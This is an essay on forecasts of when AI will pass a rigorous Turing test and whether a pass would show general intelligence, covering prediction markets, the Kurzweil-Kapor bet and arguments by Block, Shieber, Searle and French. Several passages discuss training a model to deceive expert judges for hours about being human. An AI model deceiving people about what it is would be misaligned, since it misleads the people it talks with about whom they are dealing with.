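Turing forecast a 30 percent success rate by about 2000, but judges easily exposed the programs of that year. Eugene Goostman's claimed pass in 2014, covered by the Daily Dot, came from a trial too small to settle anything. The first convincing evidence came in 2025 with the preprint of Jones and Bergen's five-minute study, about seventy-five years after Turing's forecast rather than the fifty he expected. His hardware forecast was more accurate. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly the storage he expected, but nobody knew how to make it hold a convincing conversation.

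Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that by 2019 there would be reports of computers passing the Turing test, though knowledgeable observers would not accept the tests as good enough. He also predicted that a computer would pass properly by 2029. The first prediction came true in 2014, five years early, with the chatbot Eugene Goostman, but it was a very safe one, since PC Therapist had already fooled half its judges in 1991.

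The second is still open, and he has never changed the date. By his own account, quoted in РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), the date alarmed people, and a Stanford conference of a thousand people discussed it and expected the wait to be a hundred years, not thirty. The same article repeats his claim that 86 percent of his predictions come true, which is weak evidence because forecasters tend to grade themselves generously.

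Forecasts by large groups have also changed a great deal. In December 2024, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, two years away. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, again two years away, and by late October it had come back to September 2027. Forecasts for the harder question about general AI have changed even more. The Decoder reported a median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier.

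Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

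One cynical explanation for this clustering is that forecasters choose dates about twenty years away because those are close enough to make their work sound important but too distant to embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. They found no support for the joke that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

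A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the resemblance to failed predictions is little evidence against predictions for 2030 or 2040. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, also published a note on an error in the paper, which Muehlhauser lists among the sources of his 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project. The comparison between experts and non-experts therefore needs caution.

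The paper's explanation of why such forecasts go wrong holds up better. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research into expert judgment to explain that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and on problems they can break into parts. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive has none of these advantages, because it happens once and the forecaster may wait decades to learn the answer. Turing test forecasters are better off because researchers now run several trials a year, so anyone can predict the next result and soon find out how accurate they were.

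Muehlhauser noticed a milder version of the twenty-year pattern. The median forecast for human-level AI had moved back by about one year per calendar year, always staying 10 to 50 years away. He suggested that people with no idea of the date choose one in that range because they see no clear path to an earlier one and would sound overconfident giving a later one. He himself predicted that nobody would have a machine capable of 95 percent of occupations within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. He was right, if only because so many occupations involve physical work, but it is much easier to predict correctly that something won't happen soon than to predict when it will.

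### Why Kapor and Kurzweil disagree

In his essay for the bet, Kapor argues against a pass by 2029 because human thought depends on senses, feelings and physical experience, and a computer has none of these. He expects Kurzweil's machine to learn mainly by reading, but thinks reading only adds to what people learn by living. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without ever writing it down. A skilled judge could therefore ask about ordinary experience until the machine said something no person would.

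Kurzweil bases his forecast on trends in technology. Computing power was growing exponentially, and he expected brain scans to become detailed enough for engineers to work out how the brain works and copy it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he argued that this reverse-engineering would lead to programs that can think like a human. Such a program could then read far more than any person, and he expected machines to also gain experience through physical or virtual bodies.

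Kurzweil and Kapor were both partly wrong about how language models would develop. Developers trained very large networks on text, which is close to the method Kapor thought would fail. Kurzweil had expected them to copy the brain from scans. The models learned to talk about love and childhood well enough that questions about human experience were among the least useful for identifying the machine in Jones and Bergen's games. Growing computing power was a better basis for Kurzweil's forecast than his theory of how engineers would use it.

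Knowledge that nobody can put into words can still help a human witness in a written test, contrary to an obvious objection to Kapor, because the witness can use it to answer a new question. Asked which foot they would put first on a wet ladder while holding a paint tin, people can picture it and describe what might go wrong, even if they have never read about it. A machine has to work out the answer from other people's descriptions. It may do this very well, though the model's poor account of fear in the Turing test among climbers suggests where it might not.

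Their disagreement is now about whether such gaps are common enough for a determined judge to find one in two hours, which five-minute games with students can't settle. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish advances that need steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from advances that need a new insight, which they can't. Kurzweil's date is reasonable if removing the last gaps takes only more training, but nobody has good grounds for naming a year if it takes something that language models lack.

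### Current forecasts for the test

At the end of October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question collectively gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass the test in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet before 2030. Reeves runs a market on the same event at Manifold, where people trade with play money. In June 2026, its 985 traders put the chance at 54 percent. An earlier Manifold market on whether Kurzweil would win stood at 60 percent in July 2025, so the two sites already differed before the 2026 models came out.

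In October 2025, the median forecast of 175 Metaculus forecasters was that an AI would pass the long, informed, adversarial test by 10 May 2029. They gave a 25 percent chance of a pass by November 2026 and a 75 percent chance by October 2033. In February 2025 the median had been 4 December 2028, so it moved five months later even though GPT-4.5's 73 percent result in five-minute games became public in between. Forecasters evidently did not think that result was strong evidence about two-hour games with experts.

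The two Metaculus forecasts seem inconsistent. A median of May 2029 implies a probability of about 55 percent that a machine passes the long test before 2030, 30 points lower than for the bet. Some of the difference arises because only the long test requires expert judges. The long test also needs a volunteer to hold it, while the bet has an organisation responsible for doing so. But the long test has a much lower pass mark, which should make a pass more likely. The 350 or so extra people who forecast only on the bet may know little about its rules, which could also affect the comparison.

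Manifold's market on a "high quality" test gave an expected year of 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. The figure can mislead because it is an average of all the possible years, weighted by their probabilities, and the last option stands for 2049 or any later year. If the earlier years averaged 2030, an expected year of 2046 would mean that about 84 percent of the probability was on the last option. Traders might choose that option because they doubt the technology or because they doubt that anyone will hold a test, so the later expected year doesn't necessarily mean that they became much more pessimistic about AI.

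The comments on that market suggest the second reason matters. One trader believed nobody had planned any tests, and another replied that the Long Now Foundation seemed committed to one in 2029. The second trader also argued that no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. Others thought one of the two men might concede the bet without a test.

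### From a pass to general AI

Whether more powerful AI would quickly follow a pass is a separate forecast. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

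According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of a Turing test pass by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Respondents changed their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a pass by the 2040s, while a good number thought superhuman AI would never come.

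These experts agreed that superhuman AI would not be the first milestone, but not on the order of the others. Some evidently rejected the analogy with people, who learn to chat long before they can do science, which would put a Turing test pass well before Nobel-quality work. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland's summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that seven of them expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years, by 2029, and that five expected superhuman intelligence to accompany it. Kurzweil's deadline is also 2029.

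The survey therefore gives no agreed interval between a pass and anything else. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend a conference on building general AI are likely to be optimists about it, and that "Turing test" meant different things to different respondents. Those who asked were told to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might win a five-minute one by trickery. Those who didn't ask may have had the shorter test in mind, and AI might well pass that decades earlier.

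Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) collects forecasts of the time between an AI passing the silver-medal test used in the weakly general AI question and the arrival of an AGI system. In October 2025 the median forecast was 1.33 years, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1.07 to 2.84 years.

That is hard to reconcile with the site's other forecasts. In the same month, the page for Anthony (2020), the question on weakly general AI, showed a median of June 2033 for the first general AI system, four years after the median for the long adversarial test. The silver test should be easier than the long one and so come earlier, which would make the interval even longer. The difference between two medians need not equal the median interval, but a gap this large suggests that the forecasts rest on different assumptions.

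The 1.33-year figure came from only 41 forecasters, some of whom may not have returned to the question since 2020. They may also have expected the silver test to happen late. With no medal to settle whether a system has passed, that judgment could come years after a system was first able to pass. The wait for AGI would then seem short only because it was measured from the late judgment.

In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general system. Four months earlier, the median for the general system had been February 2033. A quarter of the probability for the weakly general system was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters apparently believed that an existing system could meet the requirements but that nobody had yet shown this.

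In answer to another question on the site, forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general system. It would be strange for a superintelligent machine to arrive before a general one. The mismatch may arise partly because different people answered each question and medians don't strictly add up. The general system's robotics requirement may also explain some of it, since AI could surpass people at everything that needs only a computer before it met that requirement.

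Definitions matter even more when the forecasts come from different groups. Lee (2026) compares three such forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* and asks how they could be scored. The table includes these three, along with forecasts from Metaculus and Kurzweil. In *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, 이 (2026) reports that Kurzweil said in April 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast | Made in |
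|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including the silver Turing test | Median September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI can replace people at coding in an AI company | 2028 | April 2026 |
| Kurzweil | AGI, a term he admits may be vague | 2029 at the latest | April 2026 |
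| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test | Median November 2030 | October 2026 |
| LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters | AI beats top-10-percent experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 | April and May 2026 |

Different definitions could explain much of the 23-year spread. An AI could write all of a company's code and still be worse than a good lawyer or editor, so Kokotajlo's event could easily happen decades before the LEAP panel's. The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Lee mainly objects to the first row, because nobody can clearly show that a prediction with no definition is wrong. The *State of AI Report* does grade its own predictions each year. For the previous year, it counted two of ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

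Of the forecasts in the table, only the two Metaculus questions include a Turing test. A machine could meet the criteria for any of the others while judges could still recognise it within minutes. By contrast, Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when a system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts. Samotsvety conceded that this definition could date AGI too late, since judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable.

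### Why past win rates don't give a date

Muehlhauser cites a study of old technology forecasts that found that extending a measured trend usually works better than asking experts. Recent experience with AI supports this over short periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who forecast AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue. A similar forecast for the Turing test would plot win rates against time and extend the line to 99 percent.

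Forecasts extrapolated from three-party tests depend on which results are included. Early language models won less than 10 percent of their games, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent, GPT-5 won 59 percent, and ChatGPT 5.2 won 48 percent in Finland, leaving out undecided judges. A line from the early models through GPT-4.5 would reach 99 percent in less than half the time that separated those models, but a line through the last three results slopes downwards and would suggest that newer models are getting worse.

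Neither line measures progress, because no two of these tests had the same questions, judges and time limit. A trend in benchmark scores, by contrast, can be meaningful because every model answers the same questions.

The scale is also wrong for the purpose, since a perfect imitation scores 50 percent, not 99. Once a machine reaches 50 percent in short games, its win rate can stay flat for years even as it becomes able to pass in longer conversations and with better judges.

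The third problem is that developers train their main models to be useful, and usually to say they are AI, rather than to pass for people. A persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so past results depend heavily on how much effort researchers put into making the model seem human. If nobody makes that effort, a far more capable model could score lower than GPT-4.5 did.

Researchers could build a series of test results worth extrapolating. They would keep the judges' training and pay the same, let a skilled team prepare each new model, and measure how long a conversation has to be before judges are right 60 percent of the time. Nobody has published such a series, but if that length went from ten minutes to twenty and then forty in successive years, a forecaster could reasonably ask when it would pass two hours.

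### A forecast in three parts

Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking a forecast into parts, and a 99 percent pass divides naturally into three. A system has to be capable of it, someone has to prepare that system and run the test, and the result has to meet the rule. The probability of all three is a product:

P(pass) = P(capable) × P(built and run, if capable) × P(meets the rule, if run)

Multiplying three separate guesses without the conditions in the second and third terms could give a badly wrong answer. The second term is the probability of a test once a capable system exists, which may be higher than the probability of a test today because companies and journalists would be more interested.

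The forecasts for the long adversarial test give some guidance on capability, but they can't be used directly. They include the chance that nobody runs the test, which makes them too low as estimates of capability. They also count a single pass at a low mark as success, which makes them too high as estimates of the chance of a 99 percent pass rate against a strict standard.

Money is unlikely to prevent a test. At two hours per game, the 1,780 games of the equivalence test described earlier would take 3,560 hours from judges and the same from human witnesses. At $50 an hour each, that would cost $356,000 for one group of judges, which a large AI company could easily afford. The company would have more serious reasons to refuse, since it would have to train a model to deceive experts for hours and then advertise its success. An outside team could adapt a model that anyone can download, but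 that model might not be good enough.

A capable machine might still fail the test. It would have to pass with both ordinary and expert judges, and it could fail with either group by bad luck. A machine with a 99 percent chance of passing with each group would pass with both about 98 percent of the time. If judges called it a machine only slightly more often than they called a person one, its chance of meeting a strict rule could be far below 99 percent. Critics might also say that the experts weren't really experts, or that the human witnesses didn't try.

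The odds of a machine winning the bet depend heavily on how many passes the committee requires. By the earlier calculation, a perfect imitation would pass at least one of three trials 92 percent of the time, but at least two only 59 percent of the time. If one pass is enough, the 85 percent forecast on Metaculus requires about a 93 percent chance that a perfect imitation exists and faces the judges by the end of 2029. If two are required, a perfect imitation can't reach 85 percent in a single session, even if it is certain to exist and take the test. The forecast would then make sense only if the machine seems more human than real people, gets several attempts, or wins because Kapor concedes. Manifold's 54 percent is easier to defend, though with two passes required it still needs about a 91 percent chance that the machine exists and takes the test.

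The following invented numbers show how to estimate the chance of a reliable pass by the end of 2030. Here, a reliable pass means that a trial shows a machine able to pass 99 percent of two-hour tests in which informed judges, with experts as a separate group, beat chance by no more than five percentage points. If there is a 50 percent chance that a system is capable of this by then, a 30 percent chance that someone then prepares it and runs the trial in time, and a 60 percent chance that the result then meets the rule, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9 percent.

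| Change to the example | Chance of a reliable pass by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The result is certain to meet the rule | 15% |
| A capable system is certain to exist | 18% |
| Someone is certain to run the trial | 30% |

In this example, a sponsor's guarantee that the trial will be held would raise the chance more than a guarantee that the technology will be ready. Two people who agree completely about the future of AI could still give forecasts of 50 percent and 9 percent, because one is estimating whether a machine could pass and the other whether someone will demonstrate it.

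The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If reasonable estimates run from 30 to 80 percent for capability, 10 to 70 for the trial and 40 to 80 for the rule, the product could be anywhere from 1 to 45 percent. A single confident figure for a reliable pass by 2030 is therefore suspect unless the forecaster gives all three parts.

The same method shows why a date can be harder to give than a probability. If the chance of a proper trial stayed at 30 percent however long we waited, the total in the example could never rise above 18 percent, even if a capable system were certain to exist, so the forecast would have no median date. If there were a 10 percent chance of a trial in each year after a capable system appeared, the chance of a trial would take almost seven years to reach 50 percent. A machine that was ready in 2029 might not be proven until the mid-2030s, and by then several generations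 of better models would probably have replaced it.

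## Whether a reliable pass would show general intelligence

A forecaster could correctly predict when AI will reliably pass the Turing test and still be wrong about what that shows. The case for general intelligence depends on how widely the conversation ranges, since a judge can raise any subject that people write about. A reliable pass would be strong evidence if expert judges spent hours trying to expose the machine, but even a 99 percent pass rate would be weak evidence if judges spent five minutes on small talk.

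### The argument in three premises

The argument goes as follows:

1. A conversation can reach any field of human thought.
2. A competent judge will use that range, and will find any field in which the machine is much weaker than a person.
3. Only a machine with general intelligence could keep up with people in every field that the judge might choose.

If all three premises are true, a machine that reliably passes has general intelligence.

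Turing wrote that questions and answers could introduce almost any field of human endeavour. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a pass would show intelligence at all. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explains that intelligence in this debate means having thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person cleverer than another. General intelligence also requires breadth. A machine might show that it can reason about everyday life without showing that it could learn physics.

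### What a typed conversation leaves out

A typed test covers what people can do with language. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), Harnad calls this the "pen-pal" version and proposes a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must also match what people do with their bodies. His later *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000) ranks such tests by how closely a machine must match a person. The lowest level requires copying only a fragment of human ability. The next levels require passing the typed test, then the Total Turing Test, and finally matching a person's inner workings as well.

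General intelligence concerns intellectual tasks, so a machine could have it without being able to ride a bicycle. Perception matters more, because many intellectual tasks depend on it. A radiologist has to read scans, and a teacher has to notice that a pupil is confused. Typed questions can't show whether a machine could do either.

The psychologist Robert French disagrees that the typed test needs extending. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argues that "subcognitive" questions can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. These questions probe associations that people build up unconsciously over a lifetime. A judge might ask which of two invented words sounds more like a brand of soap, or whether it would be worse to bite a woollen glove or a leather one. A machine might answer the second question oddly because it has no experience of biting.

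This is a good reason to think that typed questions could expose a machine without a body, but a machine that answers them well might still be unable to do what a body does. Someone who has read enough about knots can describe how to tie one and still fail to tie it.

The length of a test also limits what it can cover. In two hours, a judge can teach the witness a new game, but can't find out whether it would be a competent bookkeeper after six weeks of training. A language model can use what it reads during a conversation, but its network normally doesn't change, so it may keep nothing afterwards unless its developer has added a memory.

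A pass could therefore show, at most, general intelligence at tasks that people can do in writing and learn within hours. These tasks still include a great deal of mathematics, programming, law and history.

### Whether judges use the range

In practice, judges rarely test for general intelligence. Most judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games made small talk, and only 12 percent of the games included a question about knowledge or reasoning.

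A machine that is perfect at small talk but gives itself away whenever a judge asks such a question would lose 12 percent of its games and win half of the rest, for a win rate of 44 percent. Under the lenient rule that requires 42 wins in 100 games, it would pass about 69 percent of tests. If it were as convincing in the other games as GPT-4.5 was with its persona, it would win 73 percent of them, and 64 percent of all its games. It would then pass reliably under that rule, in more than 99.9 percent of tests, without ever giving a believable answer about chess or physics.

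Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem if the judges keep to the same subjects. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) uses a partly red dartboard to explain what repetition can do. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land on red, red probably covers most of the board. Similarly, a judge who samples at random from all possible lines of questioning can estimate how many of them the machine could handle.

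Suppose that a machine has a general ability if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible lines of questioning. A judge tries k of them at random, and the machine replies sensibly to at least 75 percent. The chance that a machine without the general ability would do this well is less than:

e^(−k/16)

For 100 samples the chance is below about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is below about 1 in 10²⁷. But the formula assumes that the samples can come from any topic. If judges ask only about jobs, hobbies and the weather, a thousand more questions on those topics will tell them nothing about how the machine handles others.

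In an extreme case, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo", the questioner keeps to a subject she knows the programmers have prepared. The transcript looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know how she chose her questions. For the same reason, a published transcript is weaker evidence than talking to the machine oneself.

Even a judge who asks about chess or physics may learn little, because plenty of people know nothing about either. Jones and Bergen point out that a modern model has to feign ignorance of things that most people don't know. A machine playing an introverted young person could therefore avoid many hard questions by saying "no idea". It couldn't avoid all of them without standing out, because if people decline three hard questions in ten, and each decision is independent, only about six people in a million would decline ten in a row. Organisers could weaken the excuse further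 by choosing well-educated human witnesses and paying them to answer as fully as they can.

Passing a long, adversarial test with informed, expert judges would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence. The judges don't have to cover every field, because they only need to find one where the machine is weak. A judge who knows that a model loses track of where things are could spend twenty minutes describing furniture being moved around a room and asking where each piece is. Experts might also look for giveaways unrelated to intelligence, such as a standard refusal. Looking for these may cause an intelligent machine to fail, but it doesn't help an unintelligent one pass, except by using up time the judge could have spent testing its reasoning.

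### A machine that looks up its answers

Even if the judges are skilled and thorough, a machine might do as well as people by a method that involves no intelligence. Block describes one. The machine's programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense, and they store the list in the machine.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way for the rest of the hour. The programmers might give it a consistent character by writing every reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered.

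The machine would pass any one-hour test, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the wit in its replies comes from its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliant moves without needing to know any chess strategy. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Another paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

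Block's machine would have to be enormous. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. Block also describes a smaller version, which stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this version needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, which is still impractical.

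Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence meant the ability to give sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, and his description of one contains no contradiction. He is right about the meaning of the word, but someone who sees a real machine pass wants to know how it did so, and can reasonably rule out a design that nobody could build.

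Shieber worked out how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. Every extra bit of information in the conversation doubles the number of possibilities the machine has to store, so a machine with S bits of storage can handle a conversation of only about log₂ S bits.

He deliberately chose a generous value for S. He assumed that the universe could store one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which gives less than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. The limit is then about 670 bits. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the machine would run out of replies after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

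In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber estimated that a memorizing machine the size of the universe could pass a Turing test lasting at most 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduced this to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

These times assume speech at 200 words a minute, but judges in a typed test send far fewer words. If a judge sends four ten-word messages in five minutes, they carry about 200 bits, and the machine must store replies for about 10⁶⁰ possible conversations. The universe could hold that many on Shieber's generous assumptions, but the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the machine in practice. A two-hour test with 88 such messages would require replies for about 10¹³²⁴ conversations,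 too many for even the universe to hold.

The same calculation shows that today's language models can't be looking up whole conversations. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each. If a machine of that size used one bit for each possible opening, it could cover only the first eight or nine words a judge might say.

Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails against real machines. He leaves open that some other argument might show that a pass doesn't prove intelligence. In a language model, a more plausible alternative to general intelligence is a patchwork of narrower skills. The model might have learned sound methods for some common kinds of problem and superficial patterns for others. It would do well until a judge gave it a problem unlike anything in its training. The premise that only general intelligence could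 keep up is therefore plausible if judges keep inventing new problems, but doubtful if they ask familiar questions.

### Ability and understanding

The best-known argument against the Turing test is John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rule book to write replies to Chinese messages. People outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, though the man understands none of the messages. Searle concludes that a machine that only manipulates symbols doesn't understand them either.

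Searle's Chinese room argument concerns understanding, while general intelligence, as defined here, is an ability. Searle grants that the room replies as well as a Chinese speaker would. If it could also discuss law and physics in Chinese as well as an educated person, and learn new subjects as quickly, it would have general intelligence in this sense even if nothing in it understood a word. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding will want a different definition, and no typed test could show intelligence in their sense. Harnad considers his Total Turing Test immune to Searle's argument because passing it takes more than manipulating symbols.

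Shieber compares one side's view of intelligence to having a cold and the other's to being fluent in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to miss school, because a cold has a hidden cause that he may lack. But it would be silly to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only faking fluency. The ability to do many kinds of intellectual work is more like fluency, but it is harder to check. An hour of Italian uses most of the grammar and a good share of the common words, while an hour of conversation touches only a few of the subjects that an educated person could learn.

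Block also imagines a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. It doesn't need a list of conversations, so Shieber's limits on storage don't rule it out. Block thinks the computer isn't intelligent, because it only calculates the paths of particles. Yet it could match your abilities, including learning accountancy if you could, and an employer would have no reason to prefer you.

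### Intelligent machines that would fail

Even if passing the test would show general intelligence, a machine that fails might still have it. The simplest way for such a machine to fail would be to tell the truth when a judge asks whether it is human. It could also answer too quickly or know too much.

A machine might also fail the test because it thinks well but differently from people. Block warns that a good judge could recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style. Asking judges to rate intelligence instead of humanness wouldn't necessarily help, because they might be prejudiced against an unfamiliar way of thinking. Defining intelligence by judges' opinions of who has it would also be circular.

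In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), French accepts Turing's philosophical claim that a machine that passed would have to be intelligent, which he separates from the practical claim that people could soon build one. He thinks no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. If so, an extremely intelligent computer could still fail because it had not had a human childhood.

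*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) replies to French that a computer without a body can answer his questions, and demonstrates this with a simple program that used statistics from text. If people often write about two things together, or in similar ways, a program can detect the association without having experienced either. Language models do something similar on a far larger scale. French may still be right that a determined expert with two hours could expose a machine. But exposing it with questions about soap and gloves would show that it wasn't human, and very little about whether it could do a person's work.

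GPT-4.5's results also show that seeming human differs from being intelligent. Instructions to adopt a persona, including its slang, doubled the model's win rate but presumably didn't double its intelligence. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers who tested it, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. Working that out is an intellectual task that many people would do quite well. The model's poor score with a plain prompt may therefore reflect a weakness in reasoning about other people, as well as a lack of instructions.

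### The dispute in 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics at UC San Diego say they believe that general intelligence has already arrived and call the evidence clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, they look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

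They also don't rely on any single test. They sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make

Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two levels. The Turing test is a small part of their case, because passing it meets only the lowest standard and they rely mostly on expert work.

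That work is impressive, but it may be a poorer guide to a machine's abilities than to a person's. A student who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly plan a journey, follow a film and learn a new job, because these abilities tend to go together in people. A machine trained heavily on mathematics could win the same medal but lack some of those other abilities.

The four answer the objection that language models have no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. They reply that he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The example shows that a mind doesn't need to move much. It is weaker evidence on whether a mind needs perception, because Hawking could see and hear, and had grown up with full use of his body.

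In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can judge language models by how they work as well as by their output. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction. He considers this enough to explain what the models do, without any appeal to intelligence. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

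No machine could meet that requirement, because every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. A chess program's mechanism fully accounts for its moves, yet the program still plays chess well. The objection is older than language models. As Shieber recounts, a philosopher named Stalker argued in 1978 that the best explanation of a pass would be that the machine was following a particular computational procedure. That explanation is compatible with general intelligence if the procedure gives the machine its general abilities.

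Vannacci's interest in mechanism is still reasonable, because the mechanism affects what we can expect from the machine next. A model that solved problems by a general method should solve new ones too, but one that relied on patterns in familiar problems might not. We can't tell which a model is doing just from knowing that it predicts text. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment (and is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests), admits in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

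*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, accepts that AI can do many of the clever things people do, but criticizes the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip is harmless if AGI just means a machine with general intelligence, but not if the reader takes it to mean a system that can replace most office workers, as some published forecasts define it.

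Benjamin Bergen says in the UC San Diego article that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". When Turing proposed it, a machine would have given itself away mainly by its lack of intelligence. Machines now answer many questions better than people do, so judges look for other differences, such as tone and humour. Bergen says the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would.

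In their joint paper, Jones and Bergen add that the test doesn't directly measure humanlikeness either. It measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI, and both ideas can change quickly. They still count a pass as some evidence of intelligence, to be considered alongside other kinds. They argue that a model can't win by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it's compared with. This seems to overestimate what five-minute games can show. If a judge decides based on spelling and slang, a trick can be enough for a model to beat a real person who writes carefully.

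One way to avoid the problem is to test learning without any imitation. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the puzzles.

Learning unfamiliar puzzles quickly is a large part of general intelligence, and short Turing tests barely test it. But a system could excel at puzzles and still misjudge a legal argument or an angry customer's mood. A long conversation can test those kinds of judgment. A system that did well on new puzzles and also passed a long adversarial Turing test would be a much better candidate for general intelligence than one that did only one of these.

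### How much a pass should change the probability

The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that a pass should count as evidence of intelligence instead of proof. Evidence can be weak or strong, and Bayes' rule gives a way to measure it:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with general intelligence ÷ chance of a pass without it)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a machine has general intelligence, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The machine then passes a test of 100 five-minute games under the 42-win rule. Suppose also that a machine with general intelligence would imitate people perfectly and pass 96 percent of the time. A machine without it would be like the small talker described earlier, which fails every question about knowledge or reasoning but still passes 69 percent of the time. A pass is then 0.96 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.4, times as likely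 if the machine has general intelligence, so the odds rise to 0.35 and the probability to 26 percent.

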